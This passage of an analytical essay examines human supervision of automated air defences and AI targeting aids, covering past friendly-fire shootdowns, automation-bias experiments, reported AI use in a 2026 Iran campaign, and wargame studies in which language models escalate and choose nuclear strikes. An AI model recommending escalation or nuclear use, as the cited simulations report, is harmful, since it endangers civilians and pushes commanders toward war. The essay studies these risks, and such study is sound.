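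The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war by early October. It attributes only three, all F-15Es, to friendly fire. The list leaves out allied and civilian aircraft, and some entries give no cause. But it contains no known repeat of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, although this war had far more air-defence engagements than the 2003 war.

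### Where each error began

| Shootdown | First known error | Did a person approve the shot? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misreported correct radar data | Yes, the captain | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot classified the jet as a missile | Yes, on the British account | 2 |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Interference created a false missile track | No; an order to get ready released an automatic shot | 1 |
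| Flight 752, 2020 | Crew did not realign the radar (Iran's account) | Yes, the operator, without the required clearance | 176 |
| F/A-18 in the Red Sea, 2024 | IFF and data-link failures hid the jet's identity | Yes, the captain | 0 |

The Tornado entry is uncertain because the British inquiry described a crew that decided to fire, whereas Hawley's account implies that the battery was already in automatic mode. Human approval is less doubtful in the other entries that record it, and they are enough to show that requiring approval does not by itself prevent a wrong engagement. Among these cases, a strict reading of human control would have ruled out only the automatic shot that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

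Even that shot involved a person, who gave an order without realising what it would set off. In most of these cases, an error passed back and forth between people and machines until it looked like a fact. The operator near Tehran trusted a bearing that was wrong because nobody had aligned the radar. Gettysburg's crew took the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy, when their own equipment had failed. Blaming either the human or the machine overlooks this exchange. So does counting the person as an independent check, since a second check adds much less if it relies on the output of the first.

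### Errors that people caught

The best-known case of a supervisor catching an error is Stanislav Petrov's rejection of the false missile warning in September 1983. His own idea of what a real first strike would look like gave him a reason for doubt that was independent of the machine, which most of the crews above lacked. He later told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that he had not been certain he was right. A colleague on another shift might have passed on the alarm.

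Scharre notes that three weeks before Petrov's decision, the Soviet military shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. A fighter pilot fired on the airliner on orders from the ground. People in the Soviet air defences therefore made this mistake in the same month that Petrov caught a false alarm. His case shows that people can reject a false alarm, but not that they usually do.

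American officers have rejected false alarms too. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, and these showed no attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced similar warnings, and officers again checked the raw sensor data. Supervision worked in both cases, and in both the staff had a source that did not share the fault and a few minutes to consult it.

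Crews must also have caught errors in ordinary air defence, although there is little public record of most caught errors. Two possible examples are the near misses of 1991, which luck could explain equally well, and the third jet that Gettysburg's crew targeted.

Many engagements have also gone right. By June 2026 the Gulf states had intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to the top official of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). An American general credited Army units with over 1,200 successful engagements in the 2026 war and 125 in the 12-day war of 2025 (TWZ, *Army downed more than 1400 Iranian missiles and drones in Epic Fury*). Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks in five months, according to an intelligence assessment cited by Harding (*Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent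 of Houthi missiles*, 2026). Any proposal to slow these weapons down has to take into account the lives they have saved.

### Why the accidents do not give an error rate

An intercept rate measures how often a battery stops real missiles, so a battery could stop every missile and still shoot down every friendly jet that came near it. Saudi Arabia's 90 per cent rate does not show how often its batteries tracked an airliner, or what they did then. For the same reason, comparing a handful of accidents with thousands of intercepts does not establish that supervised weapons almost never hit the wrong target.

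Hawley gives a much worse ratio for 2003, when two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, even assuming the engagements were independent. They weren't, because commanders changed the procedure after the first loss.

To judge supervision, we need to know what share of the machine's wrong proposals people stop. Suppose three wrong engagements got past the supervisors in some period. They might have stopped 27 others, which would mean they caught 90 per cent of the errors, or they might have stopped none. The accidents would be the same in both cases. Outsiders could tell the difference only if armed forces published the errors their crews caught, which they have little incentive to do.

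Even harmful failures can be hard to count. On 9 March 2026 an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain and injured 32 people. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (Military Times, 2026) reports that twelve days later, after questions from Reuters, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot missile had been involved. Bahrain maintains that the missile hit a drone in mid-air and saved lives.

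Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) studied a video of the launch and images of the damage for *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot had passed over the neighbourhood, and attributed most of the damage to its explosion at low altitude. They found no sign of drone debris. It is still unclear whether this was a wrong engagement, a faulty missile or a successful intercept with a terrible side effect. The incident became public because somebody happened to film it and outside researchers looked closely.

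### What experiments add

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest in this field, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

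How far people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This is mildly encouraging for training, but it also suggests that a short introductory course could make a new operator more likely to trust the AI too much.

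In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond to bad advice. Across two experiments, more than 500 people briefly saw images of possible targets, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which lowered their accuracy. When it agreed, they felt more confident.

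In both experiments, members of the public made decisions without real consequences, and a trained crew might be more sceptical. The participants had also just seen unclear images, so relying on a second opinion was not foolish in itself. The results are strongest as evidence about a decision-maker who is unsure and has no independent way to check, which was roughly the position of the crews in the Tornado and Flight 752 cases. They are weaker evidence about supervisors who watch a reliable system for weeks and then have to notice its one mistake.

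In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had people fly simulated missions with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid did not flag, and as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. Adding a second supervisor may therefore do little good if both are watching the same machine.

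### Would training, better displays or more time fix it?

Defenders of supervised weapons can reply that all these failures were avoidable. Better training might have taught the Patriot crews to expect false alarms. U.S. Navy investigators called the Gettysburg shootdown entirely avoidable, and the Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives.

The record on training is mixed. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot was not always right, added checks before firing, and taught operators to question how the system had classified a target. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This does not prove that training can't work, because the Army had not lengthened its courses much and its personnel system still moved people on before they became experts. Hawley points to organisations that manage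 dangerous technology well, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines. But their staff deal with difficult situations more often than missile crews do, so they get far more practice at judging when to worry.

Supervisors get little practice at catching errors when the machine rarely makes them. If it is wrong in one engagement out of 100, a crew that handles 50 engagements has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing a mistake. A crew that sees none will have learned from experience to trust the machine. Instructors can add errors in a simulator, but only those they have thought of.

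Better displays are a more promising remedy for some of the errors. An arrow showing that Flight 655 was climbing might have saved it, and a clear warning that IFF had failed could have changed the decision on Gettysburg. Engineers could also give operators more chances to intervene than Patriot's automatic mode did. But a display cannot show what no sensor has detected. Even a perfectly clear screen could have shown the Tor operator an airliner flying in the wrong direction, unless the unit could detect its own misalignment.

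More time helps when new information is likely to arrive. The Tornado's path was about to change, and in 1979 the officers could consult other sensors. But on the Vincennes, several minutes of discussion seem to have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief. Waiting also leaves less time to stop a real attack. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. There were no further friendly-fire launches, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a procedure. He considers it luck that no more of them came.

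The same trade-off applies to every veto. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are wrong. A very good supervisor halts nine of the 10, but also halts 2 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. This saves nine friendly or civilian aircraft, but about two-thirds of the vetoes are mistakes, and each mistake may let a missile through. Commanders who see those results will press the crew to trust the machine more, and in a heavy attack they may be right. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a person who intervenes too much during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed, and that such attacks can require near-autonomous operation.

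### Recognition and timing

Supervisors do not always recognise a wrong engagement. Captains, operators and whole watch teams have mistaken friendly or civilian aircraft for threats. How often this happens relative to the errors they catch is unknown. The cases suggest that supervisors are more likely to recognise an error when they can compare the machine's output with something independent of it, such as another sensor or a sense of what a real attack would look like. The people who rejected false alarms could do this, while crews who misfired tended to have lost those other sources or not to have used them. Those crews were also usually under attack or expecting to be.

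Whether supervisors can act in time depends mostly on how soon they recognise the error, but acting on a suspected error also takes time. In the Gettysburg incident, people on the network had good reason to suspect friendly fire, yet almost five minutes passed without an order to stop. A command team has to believe the report, decide whose order counts and get that order to the right console. The imagined supervisor's 20 seconds at sea is therefore optimistic for a team under fire, though a lone operator with a stop switch might manage it.

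In a flash war, the order of events matters as much as the average delay. Gettysburg's two wrong shots were about a minute apart. A supervisor who had recognised the error immediately after the first launch could have prevented the second, and perhaps aborted the first missile in flight. A supervisor in a two-sided exchange has a harder task, because by then the screen may be correctly showing real missiles on their way from the other side.

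## If people approve every strike, can machine advice still drive escalation?

A supervisor who must approve every strike doesn't have to rush to stop a weapon that is already firing. But the supervisor still has to decide what to approve, and commanders now get much of their information about a battle through software. A *decision-support system* recommends targets or courses of action to a person, who then decides. If commanders on both sides rely on such systems, they could escalate the fighting by approving a series of strikes, each of which seemed reasonable based on what the software showed them.

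### How advice could carry an escalation

Suppose countries A and B, from the earlier standoff at sea, both require approval for every shot. B's missile launchers leave their base for an exercise. A's software combines satellite images of the launchers with intercepted radio traffic and rates an attack within the hour as likely. It lists four options for A's commander, with a strike on the launchers at the top. She has ten minutes to decide. She rejects the strike but approves the second option, which sends A's launchers into the field and puts A's bombers on alert. B's software detects these moves, rates an attack as likely and also puts a strike at the top of its list. B's commander now has real evidence of preparations for war, and perhaps less time than A's commander had.

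A's software assessed an exercise incorrectly, but B's software described A's preparations correctly. The list of options also contributed to the escalation. It included four military moves but no telephone call to B, so a cautious commander in a hurry picked the mildest of the four.

In the earlier model of return fire, R is the average number of return strikes that each strike provokes. When a person must approve each strike, R is the number of return strikes the software proposes multiplied by the share that commanders approve. If the software proposes two and commanders on both sides approve 70 per cent, R is 1.4 and the exchange grows. They would have to refuse more than half of the proposals to stop it. Software that finds targets faster can propose more strikes, and commanders then have to refuse a larger share to stop the exchange.

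### The pace of targeting in Iran and Gaza

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 provides the most public evidence of how fast AI-supported targeting can run. American forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to search drone footage. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer, describes how Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, adds that Claude helped rank the targets and assess the damage after each strike.

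People still made the decision to fire, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. A CENTCOM spokesman said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so its contribution to that pace is an inference.

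Public claims about the time saved range from a cut of "72 hours to a few hours" to a cut of "hours or days to seconds". They probably measure different steps, since a computer can match an image to a database in seconds, but a full targeting cycle includes moving an aircraft into range. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that targeting information which once took 12 hours now takes under a minute, but does not name a source. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the best-known figure, 1,000 targets on the first day, to The Washington Post.

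| Claim | Origin | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | CENTCOM, cited by The Washington Institute | Official, though O'Connor dates the same total to one month |
| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of CENTCOM | Official, without a published measurement |
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post, cited by Georgia Tech | Reported |
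| 12 hours cut to under a minute | Republic World | Unsourced |
| About 20 seconds per approval in Gaza | +972 Magazine, from unnamed officers | Disputed by the Israeli military |
| Time per approval in Iran | None found | Unknown |

The pace alone is not enough to tell how long officers spent on each approval, because the number of approvers is not public. A single officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers sharing the work could have spent nearly half an hour on each. Planners also tend to prepare the opening targets of a war in advance, so officers may have reviewed many of them weeks earlier.

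The Gaza figure comes from a 2024 investigation by +972, an Israeli magazine. Intelligence officers told the magazine they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account and said its analysts examine targets independently. Republic World gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, again without a source. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations would include about 100 wrong people, and checking the target's sex would catch few of them.

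More time would not have helped an approver who had only the same bad data. A missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 165 people. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, describes preliminary Pentagon findings that an American cruise missile was probably responsible and that the strike used outdated coordinates. Those reports do not establish whether Maven proposed the target. Recent satellite images showed a wall between the school and the neighbouring military site, so an officer who saw them could have questioned the coordinates.

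### Language models in the leader's chair

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend policy as well as targets. Researchers have tested their judgement mostly by having them play countries. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations, which chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one that started peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyber attack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

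All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant decline in any scenario. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear action about 7 per cent of the time, once with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

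*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

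The rules of the game partly explain this. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A player who wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate. No humans played under the same rules, so it is hard to know whether people would have escalated less. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Its opponent was in a similar position to B's crew in the standoff at sea, who could see missiles coming but didn't know that a mistake had caused the attack.

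For commanders, the most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games against the others. Payne notes that the scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not account for the whole change. If the deadline explains much of it, a crisis could make the model's advice more aggressive just when the commander has least time to question it. Testers who tried the model only in scenarios without a deadline would not see this change.

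### From playing a leader to advising one

In the wargames, a model that plays a country chooses the action itself, whereas a commander who receives advice can reject it, ask for other options or call a colleague. The wargames therefore show what a model might recommend, but not how often a person would follow it. Rivera and colleagues also make this distinction and consider advice the safer use, but they warn that people who come to rely on it might follow it with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge.

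*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a role closer to that of an adviser. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that also develops AI for the American military. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. Each model answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

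Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's much higher 95 per cent, because they are percentages of answers and his is a percentage of games. A typical game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 45 per cent of such games. A small tendency in single answers can therefore add up to a large risk over a long crisis, although real choices would not be independent and a person would review each one.

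The models also gave inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked an escalation question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A staff officer who asked once would see one recommendation with a plausible rationale, and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The advice can also depend on language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a scripted crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models chose a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

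This sensitivity can also be useful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario from the 2024 study with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

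The study covered one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. But the result weakens the idea that language models escalate by nature. It also means that a hurried or hawkish staff could push the advice toward escalation with a sentence or two, and the adversary could not check which sentences they had used.

### How the models compare with people

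*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is a rare direct comparison of human experts and language models in a wargame. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 runs for each set-up.

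GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon, though only to help with targeting. The president's instructions to protect American troops and avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated team members hardly argued, and describing them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the teams' choices.

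A commander might consult several simulated advisers hoping to hear disagreement, but this result suggests that they could agree for no good reason. The models are old, and newer ones may produce better debate. The experts and the models also played separately, so even this study does not show how the experts would have responded to a model's recommendation.

Researchers could test whether machine advice drives escalation by putting officers through the same crisis with aggressive advice, cautious advice or none, and comparing their decisions. No published experiment appears to have done this with commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias at the US Military Academy with that of the general public, but its participants identified targets rather than managing a crisis. The worry that machine advice would push commanders towards war is reasonable, but it rests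 on combining two separate findings, that models sometimes recommend escalation and that people sometimes defer to machines.

### Can automation buy time?

Automation could make a crisis safer. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that many uses of automation in nuclear operations could improve reliability, reduce accidents and give decision-makers more time. Suppose a missile will arrive in 15 minutes and analysts need 10 minutes to identify it, which leaves the commander 5. If software does the analysis in 1 minute, the commander has 14 minutes to consult another sensor or call the other side.

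In the Iran war, for example, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A pilot who hears about a missile battery half an hour earlier can fly around it, which doesn't require anyone to fire sooner.

Faster analysis gives commanders more time most reliably when something fixed sets the deadline, such as a missile's flight time. It gives them much less when the deadline depends on how fast the adversary can act. In the 15-minute example, A's commander gains nine minutes from the software. If B's software allows B to strike ten minutes sooner, A's commander has four minutes left, one fewer than before either side had the software. Horowitz and colleagues accept that the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias,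 could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They also expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will take the greatest risks with automation, and those states already have the least time.

Commanders can also use the time they save to attack more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. In his view, leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. The technology would allow a slower, more careful campaign with the same number of strikes if a commander chose to run one.

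Better information could reduce escalation even if it gave decision-makers no extra time, by exposing a false alarm or showing that launchers have left for an exercise. But the evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate is not strong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. That finding concerns earlier technology and civilian harm, so it is only indirect evidence about crises between states. Officers rejected false nuclear warnings in 1979 and 1980 by checking separate sensors. Software could make that comparison faster, or it could merge the readings into one confident score that hides disagreement between the sensors.

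### Flash war or fast decision-making?

A commander who considers each strike and could refuse it is intervening, even if the strikes come quickly. Most crises shaped by machine advice would therefore involve ordinary decision-making under severe time pressure and would not be flash wars. They can still lead to war, but people have chances to stop the escalation.

The Iran campaign belongs in this category. Governments chose to start it, and there is no public evidence that American and Iranian software drove each other's recommendations. By late November, the fighting had lasted nearly nine months. The campaign shows how quickly one side can produce and approve targets, but a flash war also requires the two sides' systems to react to each other.

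An exchange in which humans approve every shot can still amount to a flash war if approval is a formality. Suppose an officer has 20 seconds, sees only the software's summary and has never refused a recommendation. Removing that officer would speed up the exchange by 20 seconds and change little else. If both sides worked this way, their systems would in effect be responding to each other. The practical test is whether the approvers could have learned something in the time available that would have changed their answer, and whether they were free to act on it.

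### What "meaningful" would have to add

Under the standard in Article 36's 2016 paper, an officer who presses a button at every prompt without understanding the situation does not exercise meaningful human control. But an officer can understand a target thoroughly and still not know how the adversary will react if it is destroyed. For the standard to cover escalation, the officer would also need to know whether the strike might look like preparation for a larger attack, and have the authority to refuse a lawful strike for that reason. The machine's list of options would have to include waiting and contacting the adversary. The time allowed for approval would have to depend on the real deadline, not on how quickly the software can produce the next target.

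These requirements would be hard to meet at 300 to 500 targets a day. An officer cannot consider the political effect of striking every truck, and few such strikes have one. A commander could instead decide beforehand which kinds of strike need a slower review, such as those on leaders, early-warning radars or nuclear forces. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in a strike on the first day of the war. Deciding to attack him called for a different kind of judgement from deciding to attack a storage shed, even though the two might look similar in a ranked list.

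The standard also has to cover the software. The December 2025 Geneva text's description of autonomous weapons excludes systems that only recommend actions for a person to approve. A state can therefore exempt its targeting software from the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button, even if the officer who presses it has no time to read the screen. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that advisory systems can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. They propose extra oversight for any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

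## Does a fast local clash turn into a war?

Automated weapons could fight a battle in minutes, but for it to become a war between two countries, governments have to send more forces, attack new areas and keep fighting when they could stop. Each of these steps normally needs an order from a political leader, who has hours or days to think. If that always holds, a flash war could at worst kill the people within range, and leaders would then decide how to respond, as they do after other military disasters.

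This objection depends only on a slow political process between the first shots and a wider war, so it applies even if supervisors are inattentive or machines are inaccurate.

### Do wars ever begin by accident?

People worried about accidental war long before weapons could choose their own targets. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) mentioned warnings that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. He complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how war might follow. He thought an accident could lead to war only by prompting someone to make a decision that started it.

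The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the 17th century to the 20th and found it difficult to name one that began by accident. He thought leaders usually intend to go to war but don't intend the war to be so long or bloody, because they are too optimistic about winning quickly. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply his argument to China and Taiwan. (Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration.) They argue that a military mishap can give a government a pretext for war but cannot cause one. An American warplane mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither created a serious risk of war.

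Officers also rarely start wars without permission. Pottinger and Turpin take one modern exception from Blainey, the Japanese army's seizure of the Chinese city of Mukden in 1931. Tokyo had not authorized the seizure, but the army acted deliberately.

In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it expects the other side to attack very soon. Leaders in a flash war would feel this fear strongly. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

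The First World War is the most disputed case. CNAS (2024) notes that political scientists have argued for decades about whether mobilisation plans made European states "sleepwalk" into it. Once one country began calling up its army and moving it by rail, its neighbours had a reason to hurry. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that anyone lost control. In his account, leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg knew that general mobilisation would probably mean war and ordered it anyway. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, he also found preventive-war thinking, a preference for fighting now rather than later from a weaker position, in Germany, Russia and France.

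The main reply to Blainey and Trachtenberg is that leaders did give the orders but probably had little choice by then. A Cold War essay in The New York Review of Books warned that American and Soviet warning systems could react to each other and produce "a mutually reinforcing alert". According to the essay, this had already happened in 1914 with slower technology. Such a war would be accidental only in the sense that neither side had wanted it.

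Both views can be right about the same war. Blainey asks whether somebody decided to fight, while the essay is about whether they would have fought without the pressure of the other side's preparations. The pressure matters more for flash wars, because a president who hears that missiles are heading for the fleet will make a decision in any case. There is no recorded war in which automated forces fought a major battle before leaders could speak to each other. But the record does show that governments that don't want a war can usually avoid one after a mishap if they have time.

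### How much time leaders had

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about 130 million dollars. President Trump ordered strikes on Iran and then cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, according to The Forge. By then, about a day had passed since the shootdown. Trump said he had asked how many people would die, been told 150, and thought this out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyber attack instead.

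The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the outcome to Iran having destroyed a drone without killing anyone. This fits Trump's explanation, but he had ordered strikes over the same drone only hours earlier. The delay gave him a chance to change his mind. If American weapons had been set to hit back automatically, they would have struck before he asked about casualties.

Events moved faster on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and other military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm things down. The Forge describes this as uncontrolled escalation, but Israeli leaders chose to strike after the drone was destroyed, and the exchange ended without a wider war.

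On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile travelled 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in under four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. No political leader could have considered a response in that time. Pakistan reportedly prepared a missile to fire back but held it because something about the launch seemed wrong. Its military announced the incident the next evening. India admitted responsibility a day later, blamed a malfunction during maintenance, and eventually dismissed three air force officers.

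Pakistan's restraint supports the objection. The missile flew too fast for anyone to intervene, but Pakistan could take longer to decide whether to retaliate. Restraint was also easier because India had fired only one missile, it carried no warhead, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Still, India did not explain the launch for two days, although the two armies had a hotline.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought each other deliberately. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Fifteen days later, shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it said militants used. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian fighters, and India later admitted losing aircraft but didn't say how many.

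Both sides then used more drones than nuclear powers had ever used against each other. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Harops, Israeli loitering munitions related to Harpy. Early on 10 May, India struck several Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. The two countries agreed to stop that afternoon, about 88 hours after the first Indian strikes.

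No public evidence suggests that the decisions to widen the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan were automated. Political and military leaders had time to decide on each stage, and Pakistan launched its main missile attack about three days after India's first strikes. The targets still became more important with each round, so having time to decide did not prevent escalation. CNAS argues that rivals step back more easily when they can communicate, directly or through others, and when both can claim success. Both countries claimed success, though they disagree about whether American mediation helped to end the fighting.

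### Drones and crews

Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board the Global Hawk. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested whether military planners think the same way. He begins with two shootdowns in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

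For the wargames, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, which played American planning staffs. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. He randomly assigned the teams to one of two versions, which differed only in the aircraft. Four teams lost an uncrewed Predator drone, while the other three lost an MC-12, a small plane whose four crew members died.

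None of the drone teams recommended military strikes. One participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three of the other teams recommended strikes, and two of them would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven games is a small sample, but all three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

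The games had no opposing team, so Katunia never responded to the strikes. The participants were also planners, whereas a president might worry more about public opinion or the risk of a long war. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people on board, the United States sent a large force to the area but did not attack.

If real commanders behave like the participants, two fleets of drones could destroy each other without giving either government much reason to continue. But the participants who showed this restraint in the games had half an hour to talk. A weapon that returns fire whenever its side is attacked will treat a drone and a crewed ship alike, unless someone has programmed it to distinguish them.

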